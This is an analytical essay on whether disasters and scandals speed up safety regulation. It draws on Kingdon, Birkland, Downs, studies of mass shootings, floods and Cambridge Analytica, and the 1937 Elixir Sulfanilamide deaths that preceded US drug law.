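# Do Visible Harms from Unsafe Technology Releases Speed Up Regulation?

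## What does it mean for a harm to speed up regulation?

Many safety laws date from the months or years just after a disaster. Political scientists call such disasters focusing events: sudden, uncommon, harmful events that draw attention to a problem and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Oil spills, plane crashes and terrorist attacks are the usual examples. Pilots and others outside universities express the same idea by saying that safety rules are "written in blood". The AVweb article *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* uses the phrase alongside another piece of aviation slang, "tombstone mentality", and remarks that deaths usually come before the rules and that "sometimes it takes a while". Some people who work on AI policy similarly expect an early, visible accident to bring safety law sooner than argument alone would.

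The saying can fail in two ways. Sometimes people die and everyone is appalled, but the law stays the same. Other times the law changes after the harm, but was going to change anyway. In American nuclear power, the change was already under way before the harm. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a 2019 conference paper by Thomas Birkland, cites older research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They found that the closed circle of officials and legislators who promoted nuclear power had collapsed by 1974, and that the civilian programme was by then "for all practical purposes, dead". That was five years before the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which many people believe killed the industry.

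### The speed-up

If a rule takes effect at time T1 after an accident, and would have taken effect at time T0 without the accident, the speed-up is T0 − T1. It is zero if the rule would have taken effect at T1 anyway, very large if the rule would never have taken effect otherwise, and negative if the accident delays the rule, for instance by turning a quiet technical negotiation into a partisan fight.

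People who say that rules are written in blood usually cite the gap between the accident and the law. That gap can be short even if the accident did not speed up the law, because a bill that was about to pass will also pass soon after an accident. The speed-up depends on T0, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe what would have happened without the accident.

There are a few ways to estimate how much a harm sped up regulation, none of them very good. One can look at bills and votes from before the event, compare places that suffered the event with similar places that did not, or average over many events, as large-sample studies do, to reduce the influence of chance in single cases. Comparing places is difficult because an event in one place can affect policy debates in others. The 2011 Fukushima accident reopened arguments about nuclear power in the United States and Europe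 as well as in Japan, so neither the United States nor Europe can serve as an unaffected comparison.

The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a favourable case for the claim that visible harm speeds up regulation. According to the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), outrage over the spill ended a fourteen-year logjam in Congress over legislation on oil spill cleanups. The Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The long deadlock is strong evidence that the law was not about to pass in 1990 anyway, but much weaker evidence about how much longer the deadlock would have lasted. A later spill might also have ended it. So the speed-up from any one disaster is probably no longer than the wait for the next disaster that would have had the same effect.

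### Five outcomes

"Regulation" is also too coarse a word for what an event might hasten. It helps to separate five outcomes:

1. Attention, which researchers measure by counting news stories, hearing witnesses or mentions in the *Congressional Record*.
2. Bills proposed.
3. Law enacted.
4. The content of the law, and in particular whether it deals with what caused the harm.
5. Whether anyone enforces the law, and whether it lasts.

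An event can greatly advance one of these stages without affecting the next. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) distinguishes the question of why only some problems reach a government's agenda from the question of why some policies that get there never become law.

The 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado drew a great deal of attention, but the laws that followed only partly addressed what people thought had gone wrong. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that the press and Congress blamed easy access to guns, violent music and video games, lax parenting, and thin funding for prevention programmes. Congress then enacted tougher criminal penalties for school shooters and increased funding for school security and violence prevention. Its options were limited because it cannot easily restrict entertainment, it does not run schools, and the gun lobby stood in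 the way of gun control.

A count of new laws overstates what events achieve. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, 2021) warns that a new law after an event is no evidence that policymakers learned anything from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

### How attention becomes law, and why it often doesn't

The most widely used account of how attention leads to law comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in and around the federal government. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, describes three largely independent "streams" of activity.

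The problem stream contains the problems competing for officials' attention. Problems gain attention through indicators (such as accident statistics), feedback about existing programmes, and focusing events. The attention an event brings is often brief. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, cite Kingdon's view that even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds".

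In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, civil servants and interest-group analysts draft and criticise proposals, a process Kingdon called a "policy primeval soup". Proposals survive if they look technically workable, fit the specialists' values, have acceptable costs, and might be accepted by the public and elected politicians. This can take years. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and who holds office. One election can transform the politics stream while the other two streams stay the same.

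A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They have a proposal ready and push it when a window opens. In rough outline, a disaster draws attention, an entrepreneur argues that it is an instance of the problem her proposal solves, enough politicians see a reason to act, and they vote before attention moves elsewhere. If any step fails, the window closes. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

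So the solution often predates the problem it is eventually attached to. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the powers of American police and intelligence agencies, became law about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, too soon for a statute of that size to have been drafted from scratch. By Birkland's account, the political right had wanted many and perhaps most of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks was created more than a year after the attacks and reported in 2004.

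DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count over 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book, but they also report complaints that researchers use his framework's vocabulary without sharing definitions. A more serious weakness is that the framework is easy to apply in hindsight, because a researcher can say the window was open if a law passed and shut if it didn't. The framework can be tested only if someone records the state of the three streams before the event: whether a drafted bill exists, who sponsors it, and whether there are votes for it.

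The economist Anthony Downs had already explained why windows close in a 1972 article, "Up and Down with Ecology", which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. Downs thought that public interest in a problem usually goes through five stages. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only experts and a few interest groups care. A dramatic series of events then brings "alarmed discovery", along with great confidence that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit them. In the fourth, interest declines because some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others are bored, and by then a newer issue has usually arrived. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals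 of interest.

Downs thought only some problems go through this cycle. They tend to hurt a minority (he suggested usually under 15 per cent of the population), to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and to be dull once the dramatic pictures stop. Problems caused by many technologies would fit that description, since most users gain and few are harmed.

If Downs is right, delay helps opponents of a new rule because they can wait until debate centres on the costs of acting. Birkland describes this tactic in the gun debate, where the National Rifle Association and its allies call it wrong to exploit a tragedy and warn against hasty decisions. There is some evidence that governments act on this timetable. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a statistical test of Downs's idea, found that organisational activity in government peaked at the same time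 as public concern or immediately after it.

Downs was more hopeful about the lasting effects of a burst of public attention. He wrote that new agencies and programmes almost always persist after the public has moved on, and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of the federal "War on Poverty" of the 1960s. Congress replaced the office within three years of his article, although some programmes it started, such as Head Start for young children, are still running. His general point may still be right, but persistence needs checking case by case.

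Baumgartner and Jones, the political scientists who dated the collapse of the nuclear circle, study policy over decades. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes long periods of stability interrupted by short bursts of drastic change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. During the stable periods, politics runs on negative feedback, like a thermostat. Pressure from one side prompts pressure from the other, and the effects of shocks fade. During the bursts, politics runs on positive feedback. Politicians talk about an issue because the public seems worried, the public worries more because politicians are talking about it, and each change makes the next more likely.

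This makes T0 harder to estimate. The same accident might fade without effect in a stable period and set off a cascade in an unstable one, so the size of the harm alone is a poor guide to its effect. A long period without change is also a less reliable predictor than it seems, because big changes can come abruptly without a disaster. For example, Congress created Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965, after a landslide election.

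### Which events count

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to refer to a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997, Birkland narrowed the term to a five-part definition that researchers could use to code events.

The event is sudden, which leaves no time to prepare a response. It is relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", such as a fishing industry or an airline's passengers. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time, so officials and companies have no head start in deciding how to present it. In his 2019 paper he adds that the main actors in the field must not control the event. A protest rally doesn't qualify, because its organisers can plan around it.

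Birkland calls anything that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event. Whether it focuses anyone's attention can be known only afterwards, and he says his theory works backwards from effects. He has argued that the effects are visible in the two years after an event, while granting that some appear and fade much faster and others take far longer. No choice of period is neutral, because a short one misses laws that take longer to pass and a long one includes laws that had other causes.

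A harm can also get noticed without meeting the five conditions. DeLeo and colleagues found that the COVID-19 pandemic fit them poorly because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one place. It still had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the news media. Indicators that accumulate fast enough can draw attention much as a disaster does.

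Birkland's larger change of mind is about what happens after an event. In his earlier work, an event made causes and consequences clearer, policymakers studied them, and better policy followed. He now calls that picture mechanistic and incomplete. More information does not always narrow an argument, and an event can widen it. After September 11, legislators dealt with passenger screening and cockpit doors, both of which the hijackers had got past, but people in the field also brought out a remarkably wide range of other ideas, most of which had been around for years. The accident at Three Mile Island did no visible damage, and the industry was able to present it as proof that the safety systems worked.

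Birkland's revised position is that focusing events can help break a deadlock or accelerate an existing trend, but do not create new politics or policies by themselves. This fits the idea of a speed-up better than the old theory did. The speed-up is likely to be modest when an event accelerates a trend, because the rule was already on its way. If the event breaks a deadlock, the speed-up could be many years, which also makes it harder to estimate. The evidence for the revision is thin. It comes from three famous American cases that Birkland had studied before, and he presents his conclusions as hypotheses for others to test. He also concedes that scholars in this area tend to pick fields prone to disaster, so they may be choosing their cases by the result.

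### Accidents, scandals, demonstrations and releases

Birkland based his definition on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Other kinds of bad news about a technology fit it less well, and they may not all affect the law in the same way.

An accident is the standard case, and the standard defence is that nobody could have foreseen it. DeLeo and colleagues note that when those responsible can claim this, blame shifts from human failing to chance. A scandal, meaning the exposure of conduct that someone had hidden, makes that defence much harder, because the documents show who knew. But the harm in a scandal may be years old and spread thinly, and insiders learn of it long before the news suddenly reaches the public.

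A demonstration of dangerous capability is a test or incident showing that a technology could do serious damage, though it has so far done little or none. In AI, an incident that reveals a larger danger while doing limited harm is called a warning shot. Such events meet Birkland's definition only because it includes possible future harm. Three Mile Island is a discouraging precedent because the accident did no visible damage, so each side could interpret it as it liked.

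A release is a decision to put a product into use. It is unsafe if the maker has not shown the product to be safe, whether or not the maker knew of the danger. A permissive release is an unsafe release in which the maker or the government deliberately does without available safeguards or rules. It is not a focusing event, because the maker picks the date and usually nothing bad happens that day. It can lead to regulation only through accidents or scandals that result from it later. In the meantime the product gains users, and according to Downs, people who benefit from an arrangement lose interest in fixing it.

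A rival expectation is the normalisation of risk, in which people come to accept repeated harm or near misses as ordinary. Focusing-event theory contains some support for this. Birkland suspects that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent. He thinks the *Exxon Valdez* spill would have shocked people less in an already industrial area, where it would have followed a long series of other damage to the environment. Road deaths, which happen a few at a time, draw far less notice than deaths in the air, although flying is safer.

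Repeated harms can also build pressure for regulation. Kingdon's transport interviewees brought up air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago had happened within months of each other. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. If repetition builds pressure, each new harm should make a law more likely, whereas if it dulls people's reactions, the chance of a law should be highest early on and then fall.

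## Do shocks change the law on average?

Most evidence that safety rules follow disasters comes from histories that begin with a law and look back for the event behind it. Accounts of the Clean Water Act of 1972, for example, often start in 1969, when oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River in Cleveland caught fire. The river had burned repeatedly since the nineteenth century, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage. Few people discuss the 1952 fire, because no famous law came soon after it.

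Choosing cases by their result in this way causes selection bias. The histories leave out the disasters that led to no new law, and often the laws that passed without a disaster. An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Of 1,000 five-year periods, each covering one risky industry, 800 include a serious public harm and 200 do not.

| Invented example | Periods | Followed by a new safety law | Share |
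| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious public harm | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Quiet | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |

A harm preceded 80 of the 96 laws, or 83 per cent, but this is weak evidence for the saying that rules are written in blood, because 80 per cent of all the periods contained a harm. If the quiet periods are a fair guide to what would have happened otherwise, a harm raises the chance of a law from 8 to 10 per cent, so 64 of the 80 laws that followed harms would have passed anyway and the harms caused 16. A historian who starts from the laws misses the 720 harms that no law followed. If history books also omit half of the 16 laws that no harm preceded, the historian will find a harm before 91 per cent of the laws.

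The same data, with 96 laws in 1,000 periods, imply that each industry gets a new law about once every 52 years. A harm that adds two percentage points to the chance of a law therefore brings the law forward by about one year on average (0.02 × 52). Every harm might speed up regulation a little, or two harms in 100 might each bring a law forward by about 50 years while the other 98 change nothing. An average over many events can't distinguish these cases, so a study can correct the historian's mistake, find almost no effect, and still miss a few events that had very large effects.

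Researchers can avoid selection bias by first listing events using a measure unrelated to the law. Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024) did this for Swiss floods in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* They identified major floods since the mid-nineteenth century from hydrological records and separately coded every Swiss flood regulation from 1848 to 2020. Only large floods preceded a fundamental change of policy, but many large floods did not lead to one. It helped if a coalition of officials and experts who wanted change was already in place when the flood came. Media and parliamentary attention mattered less. The study covers one hazard in one country, with too few big policy changes to estimate an average effect.

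### Attention and opinion

Attention is the easiest of the five outcomes to find after a shock, but it fades. In 2007 the economist Matthew Kahn published a study of five environmental disasters: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the Three Mile Island accident, the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill. He counted 52 mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings in 1979–80 and three in 1987–88. Newspaper coverage followed the same pattern, and *New York Times* stories about the disasters largely stopped within about three years. Kahn chose these five because they were famous, so his counts don't measure how often a disaster becomes news. He mentions a 1986 chemical spill in Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine and got relatively little coverage.

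It is harder to tell whether attention changes anyone's mind, because people who follow a scandal in the news differ from people who don't. In *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026) addressed this problem by choosing at random who would read about a scandal. In March 2023 they surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about their politics and views on technology companies. Ten days later they invited the same people back, and 3,986 completed both surveys. Some read an article about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained private information on as many as 87 million Facebook users through an app. The rest read a neutral article about a retailer (Office Depot in the American version).

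In all four countries, people who had read about the scandal were more supportive of regulating technology companies than those who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. The effect on how important people said the issue was to them personally was larger, at 0.44 points across the four countries. Readers on the political right changed their views about as much as those on the left. Readers also said they were more willing to sign petitions, contact a representative or protest, although the increase in France and Britain was too small to distinguish from chance.

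Anger rose by 1.58 points, far more than support for regulation or salience. Culpepper and colleagues also found that people who started out with little anger at technology companies changed their views more than people who were already angry (0.32 points against 0.13), so the effect was not limited to existing critics. They conclude that anger accounts for nearly all of the article's effect on support for regulation, salience and willingness to act. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for their other findings, because they could randomly assign the articles but not the anger. Readers also learned new information from the article, which might have changed their views by itself. For example, they learned that Facebook had escaped legal liability for the data breach, which might have made some of them want new laws whether or not the scandal bothered them.

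This effect on opinion doesn't show that scandals lead to laws. Participants read the article and answered the questions in the same survey, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last a month, and a bill may take years. They also didn't hear a company spokesman say that the problem was solved. Lack of public support may not have been the obstacle to new laws, since the average respondent in every country already leaned towards more regulation before reading the article. The result on salience may matter more for politics, because politicians can safely ignore opinions that voters hold but don't care about. The European Union and California passed technology laws in the years after the real scandal, but a survey experiment can't show whether the scandal sped them up.

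### Bills and votes

Mass shootings in the United States are a better test of what happens in legislatures. They are frequent enough to count, nobody can predict where they will happen, and fifty states make their own gun laws. They also get far more attention than their death toll would suggest. In their slides on *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra count 940 deaths in public mass shootings among 856,897 American firearm deaths from 1989 to 2014, or about one in 900.

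The same researchers published the main results as Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2020), in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy*. They found that a mass shooting leads to 15 per cent more gun bills in that state in the following year. The design, which Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) set out in the working-paper version, compares states that had a shooting with states that did not, before and after. They collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from 1990 to 2014 and modelled the expected number in each state and year as

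exp(α + λ + δt + β × shooting in the previous year + γX)

Here α is the state's permanent differences from other states, λ is the effect of nationwide changes that year, δt is the state's own trend, and X is a set of controls such as unemployment and whether the legislature was in session. The coefficient β is the effect of a shooting. A β of about 0.14 corresponds to 15 per cent more bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state.

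The result held up well in several checks. Economic conditions, demographics and existing gun laws barely predicted where shootings would occur. The effect disappeared when imaginary shootings were assigned to states at random. Each hour of evening-news coverage of guns after a shooting was associated with 13 per cent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and deadliness are hard to separate.

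This is good evidence that shocks produce bills. But the λ term removes anything that happens in all the states at once. If a massacre in Connecticut had led every state legislature to act, the estimate would have left out the national part of the response. So the 15 per cent is an estimate of the extra response in the state where people died, and the full effect could be larger.

Kahn analyzed 380 votes in the House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002 on which the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had identified the pro-environment side. Fifteen of these votes concerned bills connected to one of the five disasters he studied. He compared how the same representative voted on those fifteen and on other environmental votes in the same year. On average, representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster-related votes.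 They were also more likely to miss those votes.

Kahn's explanation is that environmentalists in Congress try to exploit a disaster by proposing more ambitious bills. Sponsors of ordinary environmental bills voted with the League 57 per cent of the time, and sponsors of the disaster bills 73 per cent. When Kahn accounted for the sponsor's record, the negative effect shrank to almost nothing. His explanation seems plausible. If it is right, votes are a poor measure of whether a disaster changed anyone's mind, because the bills changed too.

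Two House votes on nuclear liability dealt with more similar questions. In 1975 the House rejected, by 217 votes to 176, a proposal to remove the $560 million limit on the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. In 1987, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, it voted on raising the limit. Of the 129 members who took part in both votes, 25 supported removing the limit in 1975 but opposed raising it in 1987. Only five moved the other way.

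The results also varied by disaster. Representatives were 15 points more likely than usual to take the environmental side on bills about Love Canal, and 27 points less likely on bills about Chernobyl. The estimate for the *Exxon Valdez* was also negative, even though the House passed its oil spill bill by 375 votes to 5. The League's scorecard usually omits nearly unanimous votes, so Kahn's data probably leave out cases where a disaster united the House.

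A disaster can also lead to a law without changing how anyone votes. If a bill already has a majority but party leaders have never found time for it, a disaster may put it on the agenda. Kahn's method would find no effect in that case, even though the disaster could have brought the law forward by several years.

### Laws, and which way they point

The gun studies show that the number of bills is a poor guide to the laws that states enact. Luca and colleagues estimated that states enact 9 per cent more gun laws in the year after a mass shooting, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. They then paid people who did not know the study's purpose to sort the laws by whether they tightened or loosened gun restrictions. They found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions. In states with Republican legislatures, laws that loosened them roughly doubled. UCLA Anderson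 Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, a summary of the published article, puts the increase at 120 per cent.

Two people classified each law but agreed only 52 per cent of the time, so the analysis of direction relies on 37 per cent of the laws. The finding on tightening laws is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a moderate increase could have gone undetected. Luca and colleagues also report in a footnote to the working paper that shootings with ten or more deaths led to significantly more tightening laws, under both parties. They had only eleven cases of a state in the year after such a shooting, so this may be a fluke, but it is also what one would expect if only a few extreme events matter.

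Public opinion doesn't explain the loosening. A 2019 Pew survey, cited in UCLA Anderson Review, found that 60 per cent of Americans wanted stricter gun laws. *Sticking to One's Guns* (Yousaf, 2021) estimated that the Republican vote share falls by 1.7 percentage points in counties where mass shootings occur. But supporters of gun rights were better organised and more likely to write letters and give money. Republican legislators also had proposals they sincerely regarded as an answer to shootings. In The Fulcrum, a news site, the researchers point to Texas, which dropped its requirement for a licence to carry a handgun two years after a gunman killed shoppers at a Walmart in El Paso.

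In Kingdon's terms, the shootings opened policy windows, and the policy entrepreneurs with the most support in each legislature used them. If this is right, the effect should change direction when the other side organises, and there are signs that it did. After the 2012 killings at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, campaigners formed Everytown for Gun Safety with money from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. By 2020, according to UCLA Anderson Review, states were passing 42 laws that tightened gun controls and 14 that loosened them. These counts don't show how many of the laws would have passed without a shooting.

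The broadest comparison for natural hazards found no general effect on policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries. It used governments' ratings of their own progress, from 1 to 5, on 22 tasks such as early warning and preparedness, under a United Nations agreement called the Hyogo Framework for Action. The study tested whether average scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries that had suffered unusually many disasters or deaths, or unusually large economic losses, in the first period. It compared each country with its own past, using a database of 10,976 events since 1970, because a typhoon that is routine in the Philippines would be extraordinary in Norway.

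Of the 85 governments, 63 reported progress. Governments that had suffered worse disasters than usual reported no more progress than the others, and if anything slightly less. Japan's score did not change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile, which also had losses far above its normal level, reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

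Governments scored themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Nohrstedt and colleagues argue that governments had little reason to cheat because neither money nor penalties depended on the scores. More subtly, a disaster may show officials how badly prepared they were, so that they give themselves lower scores just as they start to improve. The scores also combine the content of policy with how well governments carry it out, rather than measuring new laws. The study therefore covers the later outcomes on the scale and provides little evidence about attention or bills.

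A follow-up study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), matched 673 disasters to 3,604 measures that cities reported taking in 2018 and 2019. The number of deaths made almost no difference. Economic losses led cities to take more measures, but only in countries with stable politics and a civil service that hires on merit. Only recent disasters had an effect.

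Nearly half (47 per cent) of the measures cities took were against the same kind of hazard that had recently struck the region. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer measures against other hazards. For example, a city that has just flooded might build flood defences and put off its plan for heatwaves. Part of the apparent effect of a disaster may therefore be a shift in attention from some risks to others, with little or no increase in total protection.

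### Why alarm can fail to become policy

Several of these studies find more concern without better policy. The usual explanation is that attention fades or opponents obstruct the policy. In *Defocusing disasters?*, a London School of Economics working paper, Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026) suggest a different reason, that a disaster can use up the money a policy would need.

In their model, a government that wants to be re-elected divides its resources between rebuilding, ordinary consumption and mitigation (cutting emissions so as to reduce future climate risk). A disaster affects the choice in two ways. It raises the risk that voters perceive, because people put too much weight on vivid recent events, and this makes mitigation more popular. It also destroys output, which makes every kind of spending more painful. In the simplest version, the effect of a disaster on mitigation has the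 same sign as

βακθψ − γδK

The first product is the value of the alarm. It is larger when politicians care about the future (β), mitigation works well (α), risk strongly affects the chance of disaster (κ), people overreact to vivid events (θ) and one disaster makes others more likely (ψ). The second product is the cost, which reduces mitigation. It rises with the share of output the disaster destroys (δ), the size of the economy's capital stock (K) and how much a loss of income hurts (γ). Galanis and colleagues conclude that the worst disasters, which frighten people the most, are the least likely to produce mitigation policy.

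That conclusion depends heavily on how the model is built. The severity of the disaster, δ, appears only in the cost, so a worse disaster costs more but does not alarm people more. The alarm term also looks doubtful. The simple version assumes that the chance of a disaster rises linearly with climate risk. A given amount of mitigation then prevents the same number of disasters whether people think the risk is high or low, so it is unclear why alarm should make mitigation more attractive. For the term to work, the chance of a disaster would have to rise faster as the risk grows, so that mitigation does more good when the risk is greater.

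Their evidence comes from the storms that hit Western Europe in early 1990. They classed Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands as severely affected because each had a number of disasters that year more than four standard deviations above its average. Over the following decade, these countries passed 0.303 fewer mitigation laws each than twelve neighbours did. The average country had only 0.30 such laws in the period, so the result depends on a handful of laws. The grouping is also odd, because Belgium had six disasters in 1990, as many as Luxembourg and the Netherlands, but counts as unaffected because it normally has more, while Finland counts as severely affected with two. When the researchers lowered the threshold to three standard deviations, which moved Belgium and several others into the affected group, the effect disappeared. They take this as a sign that only the most extreme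 shocks reduce policy, and they describe the exercise as an illustration of the model, not a test of it.

There is better support for the broader point that concern and policy can move separately. Galanis and colleagues cite work by Tim Wappenhans and others, who found that mainstream European parties did not pay more attention to the environment after extreme weather, and by Sam Rowan, who found no significant relationship between climate disasters and mitigation policy.

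### How far these results apply to products

Storms and shootings should affect the law differently from a poisonous medicine or a defective car. A storm has no manufacturer, and the government both failed to prepare for it and pays for the rebuilding, so it has reasons to draw attention to other issues and to spend its money elsewhere. A dangerous product rarely does enough damage to strain a national budget, so the mechanism in the LSE model should be weak. Officials organising a recall or compensation may still have less time to write rules.

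After a shooting, the debate is mostly about the shooter and the rights of gun owners rather than the manufacturer, and two well-organised sides have opposite proposals ready. After a medicine kills people, few legislators would probably propose fewer checks on medicines. The gun results are therefore a better guide to products that have devoted users or are identified with one political party than to medicines.

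An identifiable maker can help or hinder regulation. Culpepper and colleagues argue that corporate scandals are usually less partisan than political ones because the public has a company to blame, unless that company has a politically active boss. But the maker is also an opponent with money and a strong interest in the outcome. Kahn found that representatives who took no corporate contributions were 5.7 points more likely than usual to take the environmental side on a disaster bill. That likelihood fell by 7.5 points for every additional ten percentage points of a representative's funding that came from corporations. Companies tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so the money may reflect a representative's views as much as it influences the vote.

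Kahn's disasters are the closest of these events to product harms, since human error contributed to each and a company was often at fault. They are also the only ones here with evidence on how much regulation followed over the long run. By 2000 the government had spent about $30 billion on Superfund, the toxic waste clean-up programme that Congress created after Love Canal. The main American response to Bhopal was the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report their emissions. In 2004 the division that ran it had a budget of $6.6 million, out of $8.37 billion for the whole Environmental Protection Agency. Kahn thinks Superfund grew so large because there were many waste sites and their owners had abandoned them, so the government had to do the work itself. After the *Exxon Valdez*, Congress could make the owner or operator of the source of a spill liable for the clean-up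 and the damage, which gave companies their own reasons to be careful. If he is right, regulation of an identifiable maker may be effective while staying small, and the size of an agency or its budget would be a poor measure of a disaster's effect.

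## Did poisoned medicines create drug regulation?

Medicines seem to offer the best evidence that disasters lead to safety rules. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the following June the United States began to require evidence that a new drug was safe before it went on sale. In 1961 doctors traced severe birth defects to the sedative thalidomide, and in October 1962 Congress tightened the drug law again. Congress was already working on a drug bill both times, so the histories of those bills help show what the harm changed. Thalidomide also allows a comparison between countries, because it did far more damage in some than in others.

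### An untested solvent

Sulfanilamide was the first of the sulfa drugs, which cured streptococcal infections. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a 1936 *New York Times* report that a related drug had cured President Roosevelt's son of a severe throat infection. Sales boomed, which worried the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then a small agency within the Department of Agriculture.

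In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, an article for the FDA's magazine, that Harold Watkins, the company's chief chemist, found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. No law required the company to test whether it was poisonous, and nobody did, although medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

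Massengill sent out 633 shipments from early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. By the time FDA inspectors reached Bristol, the company had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without saying that it was lethal. It sent a stronger message when the FDA insisted. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists then went looking for the rest, and they and local officials recovered 234 gallons and one pint out of 240 gallons.

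The remaining six gallons or so killed 105 people, by the usual count. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists them as 71 adults and 34 children. Later accounts, such as Gaw's (2015) *Drugs that will take little lives*, often describe the victims as mostly children.

The FDA could not remove a drug from sale for being poisonous. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, it could act against a drug with a false label. It seized the product for misbranding because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product was not one. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA could not have charged the company with anything. The company paid a fine of $26,100. Its owner regretted the deaths but said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

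### Four years of bargaining

The FDA had known about the gap in the law for years. In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, the assistant secretary of agriculture, got Roosevelt's permission to replace the 1906 Act. David Cavers, a young law professor, was an outside adviser on the first draft and later wrote a history of the new law, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers, 1939). He calls himself "a biased judge", but he followed the bills closely and records the votes.

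The old Act did not prohibit harmful drugs. It banned false claims about what a drug could cure only if the government proved that the seller meant to defraud, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy did not break the law. It took ten years and $75,000 to force one company to stop calling its former horse liniment a cure for tuberculosis.

Federal agencies could not spend public money on lobbying, so the FDA assembled an exhibit of products that it could not act against under the 1906 Act, or could only with difficulty. A reporter named it the "American Chamber of Horrors". According to the FDA's official history, *Part II*, the exhibit included Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users; Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that injured several women's eyes and blinded at least one; and Banbar, a worthless treatment for diabetes.

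Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill in June 1933. Drug companies, publishers who feared losing advertising revenue, and fruit growers who sprayed apples with lead arsenate fought parts of it. The Senate passed a weakened version in 1935. The House passed its own version in June 1936 by 151 votes to 27, but the bill died the next day in a dispute over advertising. The Senate wanted the FDA to regulate advertising claims that affected health, while the House wanted to leave advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could do little more than order an advertiser to stop. The House rejected the Senate's compromise by 190 votes to 70. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, and the House adjourned without voting on it.

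Hardly anyone outside the affected industries and some women's organisations followed the bill. Cavers counted one front-page story about it in the *New York Times* in five years, which reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Still, he writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. The industries depended on customers' goodwill. Killing the bill outright would have made them look as if they had something to hide and brought on another campaign, so they wanted a weak law that the public would accept as a real one.

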